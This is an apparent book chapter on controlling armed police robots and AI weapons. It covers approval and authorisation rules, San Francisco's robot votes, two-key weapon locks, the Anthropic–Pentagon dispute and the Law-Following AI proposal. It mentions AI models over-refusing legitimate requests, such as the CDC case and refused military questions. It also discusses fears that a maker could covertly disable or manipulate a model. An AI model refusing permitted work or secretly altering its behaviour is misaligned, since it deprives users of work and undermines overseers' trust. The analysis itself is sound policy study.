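Requiring a robot to stop when its link fails can, in rare cases, lead to deaths. If the link failed just as a robot was about to stun a gunman who was aiming at a hostage, the robot would stop and the hostage might die. But to carry on safely, the robot would have to recognise by itself whether the gunman had lowered his weapon or the hostage had moved in front of him. Police can often avoid this problem because they usually work over short distances, and a ground robot can trail a cable that thick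 walls do not block.

A robot that keeps operating after it loses contact also gives a commander an easy way to bypass an operator who might object. The commander could approve an attack, have someone switch off the radio, and later blame interference. If the weapon locks whenever the robot loses contact, switching off the radio stops the attack.

### When the approver gave the unlawful order

Human approval works best when the person approving wants to prevent wrongful force. A police chief who had ordered the abduction of an opposition candidate would approve the seizure if his robot asked him to. Perfect video, plenty of time and a thorough knowledge of the law would not protect her, because he wants the abduction to happen.

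A human in the loop guards better against machine error than against abuse by that human. Suppose four of the five wrongful proposals are software mistakes and the chief ordered the fifth himself. If he reviews all five and catches 60% of the mistakes, he stops 2.4 proposals on average and always approves the one he ordered. He would stop none if he had ordered all five.

In a covert operation, keeping a human in the loop can be a very weak safeguard. By most accounts, a human was in the loop throughout the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, but the gunman's job was to carry out the killing rather than judge whether it was lawful.

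If the chief needed an operator's consent, he would have to find someone willing to give it, and that person could refuse, warn the candidate or testify later. This safeguard is weaker when the operator works for the chief, because the operator then depends on him for pay and promotion, and the chief can choose the operator and replace one who refuses.

The chief can also control what a separate approver knows. An honest operator may approve the seizure because the screen shows a forged warrant, and then become a "moral crumple zone", taking blame that belongs to the chief.

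Even so, requiring approval for each use of force makes some abuses harder, because a vague order is no longer enough. If the robot has to show the chief the candidate's front door and get his approval before seizing her, he cannot later claim that he never wanted her abducted, provided his answer is recorded where he cannot delete it.

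## Authorisation before a robot is used

A police chief who wants to misuse a robot can approve its use of force himself. One remedy is authorisation, which means that police get permission from a person or body with the legal power to give it before they deploy a robot or use it in a given way. This permission can come from people who did not help plan the operation, such as city councillors or a judge. But they usually decide without seeing the incident, and their refusal matters only if the police cannot go ahead without their permission.

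### Permission to deploy and approval to fire

Suppose a city council lets police use a pepper-spray drone against armed attackers, and a commander sends it to a school where someone has reported a gunman. Both have authorised the drone, but its operator still has to approve each spray, and should refuse if the suspect turns out to be a boy carrying an umbrella. If the council had never allowed armed drones, the operator's good judgement would not give the police permission to use one.

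In Dallas in 2016, the police chief authorised a killing by robot, but no elected official had decided whether police should use robots to kill. The officer who proposed it relied on a general rule about deadly force. Where no rule mentions robots, officers can assume that they are allowed to use them.

### Four forms of control

Elected officials can adopt a public policy on robots, a senior officer can approve each deployment, or a judge can issue a warrant. A legislature can also ban a use outright.

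| | Public policy | Senior officer | Judge's warrant | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Elected officials | A police commander | A judge | A legislature or council |
| What they know | Types of incident, but not the case at hand | The incident as it unfolds, mostly from their own officers | What officers swear to about one case | Types of incident, but not the case at hand |
| Emergencies | The policy has to provide for them in advance | The officer can decide in minutes | Police can often act without a warrant | No exception unless the ban contains one |
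| Record | A published policy and, in some places, yearly reports | An internal log, if the rules require one | The application and the warrant | None, unless the law requires reports |
| Usual sanction for breach | Internal discipline | Internal discipline | Courts may exclude evidence or award damages | Whatever penalty the law sets |

Sign-off by a senior officer is the quickest form of authorisation, and many organisations rely on something like it. New York's police leave the decision to a supervisor from a specialist unit, the Pentagon has senior officials review autonomous weapons, and the US president signs a finding before a covert operation. Sign-off adds little protection when the person signing also wants the unlawful result.

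A judge is more independent and considers a particular case. Police1's *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* (2026) reports that Ohio police must get a warrant for a drone search wherever they would need one to search in person, with several exceptions. Warrants suit searches better than force, because a judge can decide in advance whether police may enter a flat but cannot know whether the man inside will be pointing a gun at someone when the robot arrives.

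The usual sanction also suits searches better. An American court can exclude evidence that police obtained illegally, which matters to officers who want a conviction. Excluding evidence does not help someone a robot has already injured, and it would not deter a police chief who has an opposition candidate abducted and does not intend to try her.

### California's military equipment law

A 2021 California law, AB 481, requires police to get public permission for their robots. The law covers "military equipment", which includes any remotely piloted drone or ground robot, wherever the police bought it. The California Department of Justice's *Guidance for Preparing Assembly Bill 481 “Military Equipment” Use Policies* (2024) explains the procedure. A police department must publish a proposed policy at least 30 days before a public hearing, and its governing body, usually the city council, must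 then vote on the policy in an open meeting. Members may approve it only if they find that no reasonable alternative to the equipment would keep officers and civilians as safe, and that the policy will protect civil rights. Each year the department must report how it used the equipment, and the governing body must vote on whether to renew its permission.

The law also covers new uses of existing equipment. A California department that owned a bomb-disposal robot could not lawfully use it to deliver explosives, as Dallas police did, unless its council had already approved that kind of use. The statute, reproduced in Legalfina's *Section § 7070*, has no general exception for emergencies, so police who think they may need to arm a robot with explosives have to ask for approval in public beforehand.

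Enforcement is weaker, because AB 481 sets no penalty of its own and requires a department's policy to list legally enforceable sanctions only "if applicable". State agencies need no outside approval and only have to write a policy, publish it and send it to the governor. The law's definition may also become outdated. An unarmed patrol robot that steers itself is arguably not "remotely piloted", so police could claim that the law doesn't cover it unless the council had added it.

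### San Francisco's two votes

AB 481 forced San Francisco to decide in 2022 whether its police could kill with a robot. The San Francisco Police Department had 17 ground robots, five of them broken, and had never used one to kill anyone. The department acknowledged in *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022) that it had not previously had a policy on using force with robots.

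The draft policy allowed police to use robots for deadly force when the risk of death was imminent and outweighed "any other force option available to SFPD". It put much looser limits on where robots could go, so EFF objected that police could take armed robots to every arrest and search.

On 29 November the Board of Supervisors, the city council, voted 8 to 3 to let police use robots for deadly force. According to *San Francisco Board of Supervisors Halts Lethal Robot Policy* (Grimes, 2022), the supervisors first amended the text so that only the police chief, the assistant chief of operations or the deputy chief of special operations could authorise it. The amendment would have stopped a sergeant from improvising a bomb on his own authority, but it would have changed nothing in Dallas, where the chief made the decision himself. All three officials belonged to the police, and under the policy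 now in force the assistant chief of operations also oversees the department's compliance.

Protesters gathered outside City Hall on 5 December, and the next day the supervisors reversed their decision. Gordon Mar, one of those who switched, said he had grown "increasingly uncomfortable" with the precedent for other cities, according to Police Magazine's *San Francisco Officials Change Mind, Prohibit Use of Deadly Force* (2022). The board sent the policy back to committee and on 13 December approved a version that banned deadly force by robot.

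During that week, the supervisors learned much more about residents' views of the robots than about the robots themselves. Stanley (2022), an analyst at the ACLU, notes that San Franciscans found out about the police robots only because of the state's disclosure law. Without it, the department could have continued with no written rule, and residents might have heard about the option to kill with a robot only after police had used it. The policy could also easily change again, since a later board could restore the power to kill by another majority vote.

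### What San Francisco allows now

Under the San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy*, in effect since January 2023, "Robots will not be used as a deadly force option." The city's Board of Supervisors voted 11–0 on 30 June 2026 to let the police keep using the equipment (San Francisco Board of Supervisors, *Law Enforcement Equipment Use Policy*, 2026).

The ban covers only deadly force, so it does not stop a robot from using tear gas. Police may still send ground robots to arrests, searches and "critical incidents", which include potentially violent demonstrations. Governing's *The Rising Call for Regulating Police Robots* describes how police in Lubbock, Texas, used a robot in 2024 to spray tear gas into a room where a suspect had barricaded himself. When he ran out, they drove the robot on top of him and pinned him down. San Francisco's wording would not clearly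 forbid either step.

The ban is also a written rule rather than a built-in limit. The department owns two devices that attach to a robot and use a shotgun shell to break open suspected bombs. The policy relies on officers not to point one at a person. If an officer breaks the rule, the chief can impose a suspension of up to ten days, and the civilian Police Commission handles cases that call for a harsher penalty. Criminal law would still apply to an unlawful killing.

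Drones come under separate rules, which may become stricter. The San Francisco Police Department's February draft of *Department General Order 10.12* (2026) would forbid officers to use drones as any kind of "force option". But Lipton and Hussain (2026), in *EFF to San Francisco Police*, argue that the department has expanded its drone flights beyond its documented policy and escaped local and state oversight.

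The yearly reports should help supervisors check such complaints. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) states that police used small throwable robots seven times to look for suspects, that nobody was hurt, and that they used the other ground robots only in training. It counts about 1,122 drone deployments, but only from January to August, although AB 481 requires figures for the whole calendar year. The supervisors approved the report despite this gap and its reliance on the department's own audits for the finding that nobody broke the drone policy.

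AB 481 has done more to provoke disputes than to resolve them. CalMatters' *Californians revolt against police drones after rapid adoption across state* (2026) describes how the 2021 law and privacy lawsuits have turned routine local hearings into heated disputes. Police chiefs can no longer introduce drones quietly, but councils still depend heavily on the police for information about what happens afterwards.

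### Pause, ban or keep the option

Three groups that want tighter rules disagree about how long a ban should last and how much it should cover. The Policing Project wants only a moratorium while a task force studies the evidence, but would bar police from using robots to physically threaten people as well as to use force on them. Its suggested reforms include removing legal immunity when reckless or negligent use of an armed robot injures someone. Max Isaacs of the Policing Project told Governing that arming robots might sometimes be appropriate but that "the evidence isn’t there".

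The ACLU wants a permanent ban on police robots using force on people, even to push or nudge them. Stanley argues that the harm from armed robots would far outweigh any benefit. For peaceful uses, he proposes that elected officials approve a list of permitted tasks. If the list leaves out a useful task, the police could ask the officials to add it.

EFF argued in June 2026 for laws that go further than San Francisco's rules. It wants them to cover drones as well as ground robots, forbid less-lethal as well as deadly force, and stop cities from buying armed machines. A ban on buying is easier to enforce than a ban on use because purchases leave invoices, but it would not have prevented the killing in Dallas, where the police had bought the robot unarmed.

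Most places in the United States have no law against armed police robots, though San Francisco bans them. Guariglia (2026) was therefore too sweeping in writing for EFF on 30 November, in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do*, that no laws protect Americans from them. A ban can also be weakened before it passes. According to the ACLU of Massachusetts, North Dakota's bill began as a complete ban on weaponised drones, but a lobbyist friendly to the police and the drone industry got less-lethal weapons exempted.

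Police argue that they need the option for rare emergencies. William Scott, San Francisco's police chief in 2022, called it a last resort for mass violence. His department ruled out arming robots with guns but wanted to be able to send one with an explosive charge to break into a building or incapacitate an armed person inside. An ordinance takes weeks to pass and a massacre can be over in minutes, so a city that wants this option has to authorise it in advance.

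This is a good argument for deciding early, but a weaker one for the permission San Francisco first gave. American police are known to have killed one person with a robot, so a ban would rarely stop police from saving a life. Permission limited to, say, stopping a gunman who is actively killing people would also rarely lead to abuse if it stayed that narrow. But SWAT teams spread from emergencies to routine work, which gives some reason to doubt that it would. A city that allows an exception could guard against this by storing the armed attachment separately, so that officers could not take it to ordinary arrests.

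### Bills in the states and Congress

In 2024, California's legislature passed AB 2681, which would have made it illegal to build, sell or operate a robot fitted with a weapon. Nobody in either chamber voted against it (ACLU California Action, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 22 September. In his *AB 2681 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he supported restrictions in principle but objected that police sometimes use robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed people who have barricaded themselves in. The bill's author, Akilah Weber, said she felt "blindsided" by late opposition and planned to try again, according to DroneXL's *California governor vetoes ban on armed police drones* (2024).

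The penalty in the California bill was a fine of $100 to $2,000, according to CalMatters' *AB 2681* (2024). The Massachusetts Legislature's *Bill H.5444*, which is under consideration, would set a prison term of at least 18 months for anyone who knowingly operates an armed robot outside the exemptions. It would also make it a crime to physically restrain someone with a robot, so officers who used one to pin a man down, as in Lubbock, could be prosecuted. Victims could sue, and police would have to report all uses of armed robots to the state every quarter.

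Massachusetts police could still use armed robots to dispose of explosives, and to destroy property when someone faces an imminent threat of death or serious injury. The second exception allows only the destruction of property, although the Daily Hampshire Gazette describes it as covering "imminent threats", which makes it sound as if police could attack the person making the threat. A police chief might still try to use this exception to justify an attack on a person. The Dallas robot set off its charge on the other side of a wall from the gunman, and a lawyer could describe that as destroying a wall. Courts would probably look at what the police were trying to do, but legislators could close the gap by forbidding any use that police expect to injure someone.

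According to the law firm Mintz (2026), the Massachusetts House passed the bill 155 to 1 in May 2026, and it was before a Senate committee in June. Other states have considered different limits. Governing mentions a New York bill that would also cover unarmed police robots that might injure people, and Popular Science's *New York law would ban civilians from weaponizing robots* describes a Montana proposal that would bind local police as well as civilians.

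Members of Congress have proposed both tighter and looser limits on arming drones. Roll Call's *Spending bill would block DHS from arming long range drones* (January 2026) reported on a plan to restrict the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE. Such budget bans usually lapse unless Congress renews them. The Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026) announced a bill for a pilot programme on police drones with non-lethal devices, for use against active shooters and hostage-takers.

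### Europe's rule for live facial recognition

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, offers a model that combines a ban, a public law and case-by-case permission. It bans police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to search for certain victims and missing people, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in listed serious crimes. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed a law allowing them. Police must also notify regulators and get authorisation for each use from a judge or an independent authority whose decision is binding.

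Under the AI Act, police can start using facial recognition without authorisation in an urgent case if they request it within 24 hours. If the judge or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and the results. This works tolerably well for facial recognition because deletion undoes part of the harm. A shot can't be undone, and a similar exception for armed robots would in effect let police shoot someone and request authorisation afterwards. A robot law that borrowed from the AI Act would need someone independent on call at all hours to authorise use, at least for any weapon that can kill.

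The AI Act also does not apply to systems that a state uses exclusively for national security. An intelligence service could therefore search a crowd for a dissident's face without the authorisation that police would need, unless national law required it. The exemption depends on the purpose, not the agency, so the rules would still apply to a police force that borrowed the service's software for an ordinary investigation. But officials who want to avoid a judge have an incentive to describe an investigation as a matter of national security. A law on armed robots with the same exemption would not apply to covert operations, where independent permission is hardest to get.

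### A weapon that needs two keys

All these rules depend on people obeying them. Engineers could make authorisation a built-in limit by designing the robot's weapon to stay locked until two people have given valid permission.

Nuclear weapons provide the precedent. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons in Europe with permissive action links, locks that keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The government feared that a rogue officer, an ally or a thief might otherwise set one off. A separate two-person rule prevents anyone from handling or launching a nuclear weapon alone.

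On a police robot, the lock could work like this:

1. The firing circuit stays open, so the weapon cannot fire, and a small computer that the robot's operator cannot reprogram controls the circuit.
2. A commander requests permission to use one robot in one place for a fixed time, and gives the reason.
3. The commander signs the request digitally with a secret key. A duty judge or civilian official outside the police reviews it and signs with a different key.
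4. The computer on the robot checks both signatures, the place and the time, and then unlocks the weapon.
5. The operator still approves each use of force, and the weapon locks again when the time runs out.

The robot needs to store only the information for checking signatures, which cannot be used to forge them, so someone who stole the robot could not unlock it. The outside official would keep a copy of each request, and the chief could not delete it. An operator could also check the signatures before acting, which would make it harder for a chief to deceive the operator with a false authorisation and later shift the blame.

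A robot's weapon could be kept locked until someone outside the police chief's control signs an authorisation. A chief who wanted an armed robot to seize an opposition candidate would then have to persuade that person to sign, or do without the weapon. An operator with a grudge could not fire alone, and the weapon would stay locked even if a hacker took over the steering.

The second person's independence matters more than the second key. If the chief could appoint both people, the lock would help to stop his subordinates from using the robot without his permission, but it would not stop him from misusing it. Nuclear locks have the same weakness. They help to stop soldiers from using a weapon without the president's permission, but an American president can order a launch without anyone else's consent. Users may also bypass a lock they find inconvenient. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch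 officer, said that the Air Force had for years set its Minuteman launch codes to eight zeros to avoid delay, although the Air Force denied this.

Making the outside official easier to reach can also make the check easier to evade. Suppose, using invented figures, that each official independently answers 80% of urgent calls in time and wrongly signs 20% of the unlawful requests they see. With one official on call, police would get no timely answer in 20% of emergencies. With three, that would fall to 0.8%. But a chief who could try all three would get an unlawful request signed about 49% of the time if they all answered. The system could keep that figure at 20% by treating the first answer as final. Any force that adopted such a lock would have to deal with this trade-off.

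A false request can also deceive an honest official into signing. The chief could claim that the candidate was holding hostages, and a judge woken at night might have only the chief's word and a few seconds of video to go on. The signed request would at least preserve the lie as evidence.

A lock on a robot's weapon does not stop the robot from hurting people in other ways. The Dallas officers attached explosives to a machine that had no firing circuit to lock, and the Lubbock robot pinned a man down with its own weight. A robot that can hold a person could abduct the candidate while its weapon stayed locked. To prevent that, designers would have to put the robot's grip under the same control. They would then have to decide whether the robot should need two signatures to drag an unconscious person out of a fire.

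## Who may set or remove a robot's limits

The designer of a robot's limits decides which actions they block, and anyone who can reprogram the limits can remove them. The manufacturer or the government using the robot could control these limits, or a legislature could fix them by law. In 2026, the American government and the AI company Anthropic fought in two federal courts over who should control such limits, and the dispute is still going on.

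### What makers have promised

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Unitree and four other robotics companies published an open letter promising not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help others do so. They also promised to review customers' plans where possible and explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They said they did not object to the existing technologies governments use to defend themselves and enforce the law.

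The pledge binds only the companies that signed it and sets no penalty for breaking it. A signatory or its new owner can drop it. A technical feature that stopped customers from arming a robot would be a built-in limit, but the companies promised only to look into one.

The drone maker Skydio did not sign the letter, but many people believed it had similar rules. In June 2026 its chief executive, Adam Bry, said on a podcast that he had "gotten some things wrong" by suggesting the company would stop the military from arming its drones. He now thinks it is misguided for people in a Silicon Valley office to ban a use because it "seems evil or bad". EFF concludes that Skydio will not restrict what its customers do. This goes further than what Bry said, because the question was about the military. But Skydio also supplies whole fleets of drones to American police, and EFF notes that police have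 adopted military equipment before.

Bry has a point, because a company that refuses to let anyone arm its drones also refuses a country defending itself against invasion, and the people living there have no say in the decision. But if every maker took his view, the only limits on an armed drone would be those its user accepted.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's AI model Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes what happened next, mostly from undisputed facts. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

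In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to let it use Claude "for all lawful uses", with no other restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two. On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI services.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be very serious. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In an interview with The New York Times on 12 February, he argued that constitutional protections in the armed forces depend partly on people who would disobey illegal orders, and that fully autonomous weapons might remove those people.

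Engineers could eventually answer the argument about reliability by building a better model, but that would not answer the argument about illegal orders, because a more reliable weapon would also carry out illegal orders more reliably.

However, Anthropic's two exceptions would not have stopped any weapon from carrying out an order. Anthropic's safeguards in the commercial version of Claude can detect harmful use as it happens and sometimes block it. The monitoring software in Claude Gov, the version for national security agencies, only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. The usage policy was a contractual promise that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, so it was a written rule, like San Francisco's ban on deadly force by robot, and not a built-in limit.

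The exceptions would also have missed some of the most important cases. A ban on autonomous warfare would not have covered the killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, because a human gunman reportedly fired the weapon. The policy allowed offensive cyber operations, so it is unclear whether its exceptions would have covered the fictional Cyber SEAL Team Six.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that other suppliers would never hold "any veto power" over his department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for companies whose products might expose the government to spying or sabotage. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Together, the threats treated the company as both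 essential and a danger to national security.

Amodei replied publicly that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. He accepted that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and said that Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation. On 27 February, before the deadline passed, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military.

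### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising the government's views on AI, and had given the company no proper chance to respond beforehand. The Pentagon had first argued that Anthropic might secretly keep access to Claude after delivering it, but by the time of the ruling it had backed away from that argument and conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Lin added that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

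The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, deferred more to the Pentagon. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of courts managing how the military gets AI during a war.

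On 25 September the court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude’s design" to stop it from performing national-security functions (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the government" and said she saw no evidence of malice by the company (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

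The two statutes differ, and the judges also disagreed about the risk. Lin found no basis for believing that Anthropic would sabotage its model, while Katsas thought it reasonable to fear that the company would change it. Katsas's reasoning could affect other makers, because the Pentagon in effect feared a built-in limit that it had not agreed to. A company that trains its model to refuse some orders might now worry about being treated as a security risk. A limit that the contract openly allows should be safer, though a government that insists on "any lawful use" may not sign such a contract.

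On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the September ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it, because in three major cases since 2018 it has reversed panels that sided with the executive. Meanwhile, the ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its contractors from using Anthropic's products in defence work.

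Even if Anthropic won completely, it would not decide what the Pentagon does with AI, because the Pentagon could buy from another company. Suppose five companies make a good enough model, and each independently has a 60% chance of refusing to supply it for a given purpose. The chance that all five refuse is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. The Pentagon could therefore get round one company's refusal as easily as General Xu's superiors got round his.

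### The case for leaving it to the government

Voters can remove a president, and Congress can stop paying for a weapon, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If companies may set limits on military action, they might choose limits the public dislikes. For example, people who approve of Anthropic's two exceptions might object if another supplier, worried about its sales in China, refused to let its software help defend Taiwan.

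The military also needs equipment that works when it is needed. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) used the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the court record suggests that the refusals were malicious. A ship's crew under missile attack could not wait for a fix, as a health agency usually can. Tests have also found that AI models refuse many military questions that veterans consider legitimate.

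These are good reasons to stop a company from secretly changing a weapon or switching it off remotely, but weaker reasons to reject a limit that the government knew about and tested before it bought the machine. Armies usually accept a similar limit on their soldiers, who have a duty to refuse manifestly unlawful orders.

A Defense Department official told NOTUS that responsibility for using AI lawfully rests with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". This is a sensible way to assign blame, but it offers little protection when someone at the top of the chain gives an unlawful order to a loyal operator. An "any lawful use" clause has a similar weakness, because during a secret operation the government's own lawyers will usually decide which uses are lawful.

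### What Memorandum 11 requires

Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 on 5 June 2026. It covers the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other federal agencies with a national security role, but not city police. The phrase "any lawful use" does not appear in the text the White House published, but the memorandum gives the government similar control over its suppliers.

Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block, disable or degrade an AI system their personnel depend on. They must also prevent companies from making material changes to such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. If a company repeatedly acts against the memorandum's policies, agencies must end its contracts as far as the law permits. They can grant exceptions of up to a year but must report them to the White House.

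The memorandum does not forbid built-in limits. The maker cannot interfere with a limit that an agency has approved and controls. The memorandum also requires AI systems to operate in accordance with the law, and defines the chain of command as a way to accomplish "a lawful objective". An agency could cite both passages to justify buying robots that refuse clearly illegal orders. But it does not have to buy them, and it must choose AI that is "steerable", meaning that people can shape the system's internal behaviour towards the objectives they set. People who can do that may also be able to remove a trained refusal.

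The memorandum keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for respecting civil liberties and bans unlawful surveillance. But it creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and it calls for a classified annex. It also cancels President Joe Biden's 2024 memorandum, along with related guidance that had listed prohibited uses of AI. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) argues that the new text only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Officials who want to obey the law will find clear instructions in the memorandum, but it gives nobody outside the executive the power to object if an agency head wants a robot's limits removed.

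### Making machines answer to the law

In *Law-Following AI*, Cullen O'Keefe and his co-authors propose a third answer, that the law should require AI agents, at least in government and other high-stakes work, to refuse illegal orders and to refuse to carry out lawful ones by illegal means. They define an AI agent as a system that can do anything a skilled person can do at a computer. Their rule could therefore apply to software that plans a robot's mission, but not to a simple remote-controlled robot, which cannot reason about its orders and would need something like a lockout.

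Under the proposal, AI agents would have legal duties without legal rights. The law already treats young children in roughly the opposite way, giving them rights but few duties. A court could find that an AI agent had broken the law, but the agent would not gain the right to own property or sue. One objection is that a tool cannot have duties, since people blame the stabber, not the knife. O'Keefe and his co-authors reply that if a knife could detect an imminent murder and retract its blade, it would be reasonable to require it to do so. Developers and users would keep their own legal responsibilities, including a duty to make sure the agent obeys the law.

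Because a machine does not fear prison, the proposal relies on design rather than punishment, much as a speed bump slows drivers before anyone has to fine them. The law already builds obedience into corporations. American states charter them only for lawful purposes, and courts can dissolve one that keeps breaking the law. People with serious criminal convictions usually cannot get a security clearance, and the article argues that governments should be equally careful about which AI agents they trust with power.

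O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, argue that official immunity and pardons make after-the-fact lawsuits and prosecutions too weak a safeguard. Few of the more than 40 scholars at the workshop disputed that legal liability would deter government AI agents less than it deters government employees. The article therefore suggests requiring government agencies to show that an AI agent follows the law before they use it. It also suggests rules to nullify some acts by AI agents, and technical controls to keep AI henchmen from running on large computer systems.

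The agents would not have to follow every law perfectly. The article gives priority to the central parts of criminal, constitutional and tort law. It would let an agent take some legal risks, because one that refused at the slightest doubt would be of little use.

Hegseth's complaint about suppliers having a veto does not apply to a limit set by the legislature. O'Keefe and colleagues also point out that laws, unlike a company's moral principles, have recognised written sources and courts that can settle disputes about their meaning.

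### Intent and mistakes about the law

Many crimes require a guilty mind, and it is doubtful whether a machine can have one. *Law-Following AI* suggests that courts could infer an AI agent's intent from its instructions, its behaviour and any written record of its reasoning, much as they already infer people's intent from their actions. Judges also attribute intentions to corporations. If none of this works, lawmakers could write separate offences for AI agents that do not require a guilty mind.

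Suppose a robot seizes an opposition candidate because a police chief has shown it a forged warrant. If the offence had no mental element, the robot would have broken the law, so designers might make it refuse genuine warrants too. The article suggests a better test, which is whether a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. Intent matters a great deal when a court decides whether someone deserves prison, but a built-in limit is meant to stop the abduction, so the objection about intent is not very damaging.

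Machines can also get the law wrong. On one set of tests cited in the article, GPT-4 applied legal rules to facts correctly 82.2% of the time, but language models recalled the rules correctly only 59.2% of the time. AI has improved quickly since those tests. In 2022, GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B on law school exams, while OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades in 2025. The article also proposes that agents consult human lawyers in hard cases.

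A police robot has to find out facts that a law exam would supply. The rule on deadly force is fairly easy to state, but knowing more law would not help a robot tell whether a man with a knife is about to attack someone. A limit based on legal reasoning should therefore work better on orders that are illegal on their face, such as an order to hold someone without a warrant, than on split-second decisions about force.

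O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that an AI agent might learn that men commit more violent crime than women, and so refuse a request from a man that it would accept from a woman. They add that a law police rarely enforce could become much harsher if machines applied it every time. People often resent perfect enforcement even of laws they support, such as traffic rules.

### When the law itself is unjust

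In *The Law-Following AI Framework*, Katalina Hernandez Delgado objects that laws can lag behind social change and reflect the prejudices of powerful groups. General Xu's case shows how serious this can be, since a robot that followed Chinese law as his court-martial applied it would have gone into Beijing.

O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the law is not a complete guide to morality. They claim that laws made democratically are a more legitimate source of limits than principles chosen by an AI company, which gives them no reason to defend a dictator's decrees. But democracies have unjust laws too. For decades, American courts upheld laws that segregated black people from white people, and police robots that followed the law would have enforced them.

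Law-following robots and robots without built-in limits would both have enforced segregation, but the latter would also have obeyed orders to beat people whom the law protected. A law-following robot is therefore better at refusing orders than a merely obedient one, but worse than an officer whose conscience goes beyond the law. It compares less favourably when someone needs help to resist an unjust rule, since current models already withhold such help too often.

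Hernandez Delgado also asks whether machines should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. Suppose a law forbids robots to strike or hold peaceful protesters. A robot that followed only the wording could block the exit of a square and trap a crowd without touching anyone. To recognize that this was wrong, it would have to understand the law's purpose. Hernandez Delgado argues that interpreting a law's purpose brings back the disagreements about values that the proposal was meant to avoid. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that designers would have to choose between following a law's wording and following its purpose. Hernandez Delgado's objection seems too strong, because human judges also disagree about the purposes of laws, and appeal courts can settle those disagreements. But it does show that whoever designs a law-following machine will have to make moral choices.

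### When government lawyers approve a secret order

A robot that follows the law is of little use if the people giving it orders can also decide what the law means. In 2002, the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel secretly advised the CIA that waterboarding and other harsh interrogation methods were not torture under American law. The department withdrew its main opinion on torture two years later, after the CIA had used the methods. In 2010, the same office advised that the government could lawfully kill Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen in Yemen whom it regarded as an al-Qaeda leader. A drone killed him in 2011. Most of the legal reasoning became public only in 2014, after a court ordered its release.

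A robot's response to opinions like these would depend on how its designers had told it to decide what the law requires. Executive agencies normally treat the Justice Department's opinions as binding, and a robot that did the same would obey them. The workshop proceedings discuss another method, having the AI agent predict what a court would decide. That would make the robot more independent of the president's lawyers, but courts rarely rule on covert operations, so it would have few decisions to learn from. It might also see only the facts the agency chose to give it.

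AI could make this problem worse. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to be subject to the law and also to help write, interpret and enforce it. If a president used an AI system to draft a secret legal opinion and the robot ran on the same model, the robot might well find the opinion convincing.

Human employees do not reliably resist such legal opinions either. CIA interrogators used the methods the lawyers approved, and in 2005 Congress gave them a legal defence that took into account their reliance on legal advice. But some CIA staff raised concerns despite the lawyers' approval, and those concerns prompted the inspector general's review.

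Designers could set separate rules for the gravest acts. A robot might reject any order to kill a political candidate, whatever legal opinion came with it. For some other acts, such as the planned killing of one of the country's own citizens, it could require a judge's digital signature, much as a two-key lock requires a second key. The president's lawyers could then no longer unlock the weapon by themselves, although the judge would usually hear only the government's side and might approve a bad case or block a good one.

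### Machines that only appear to comply

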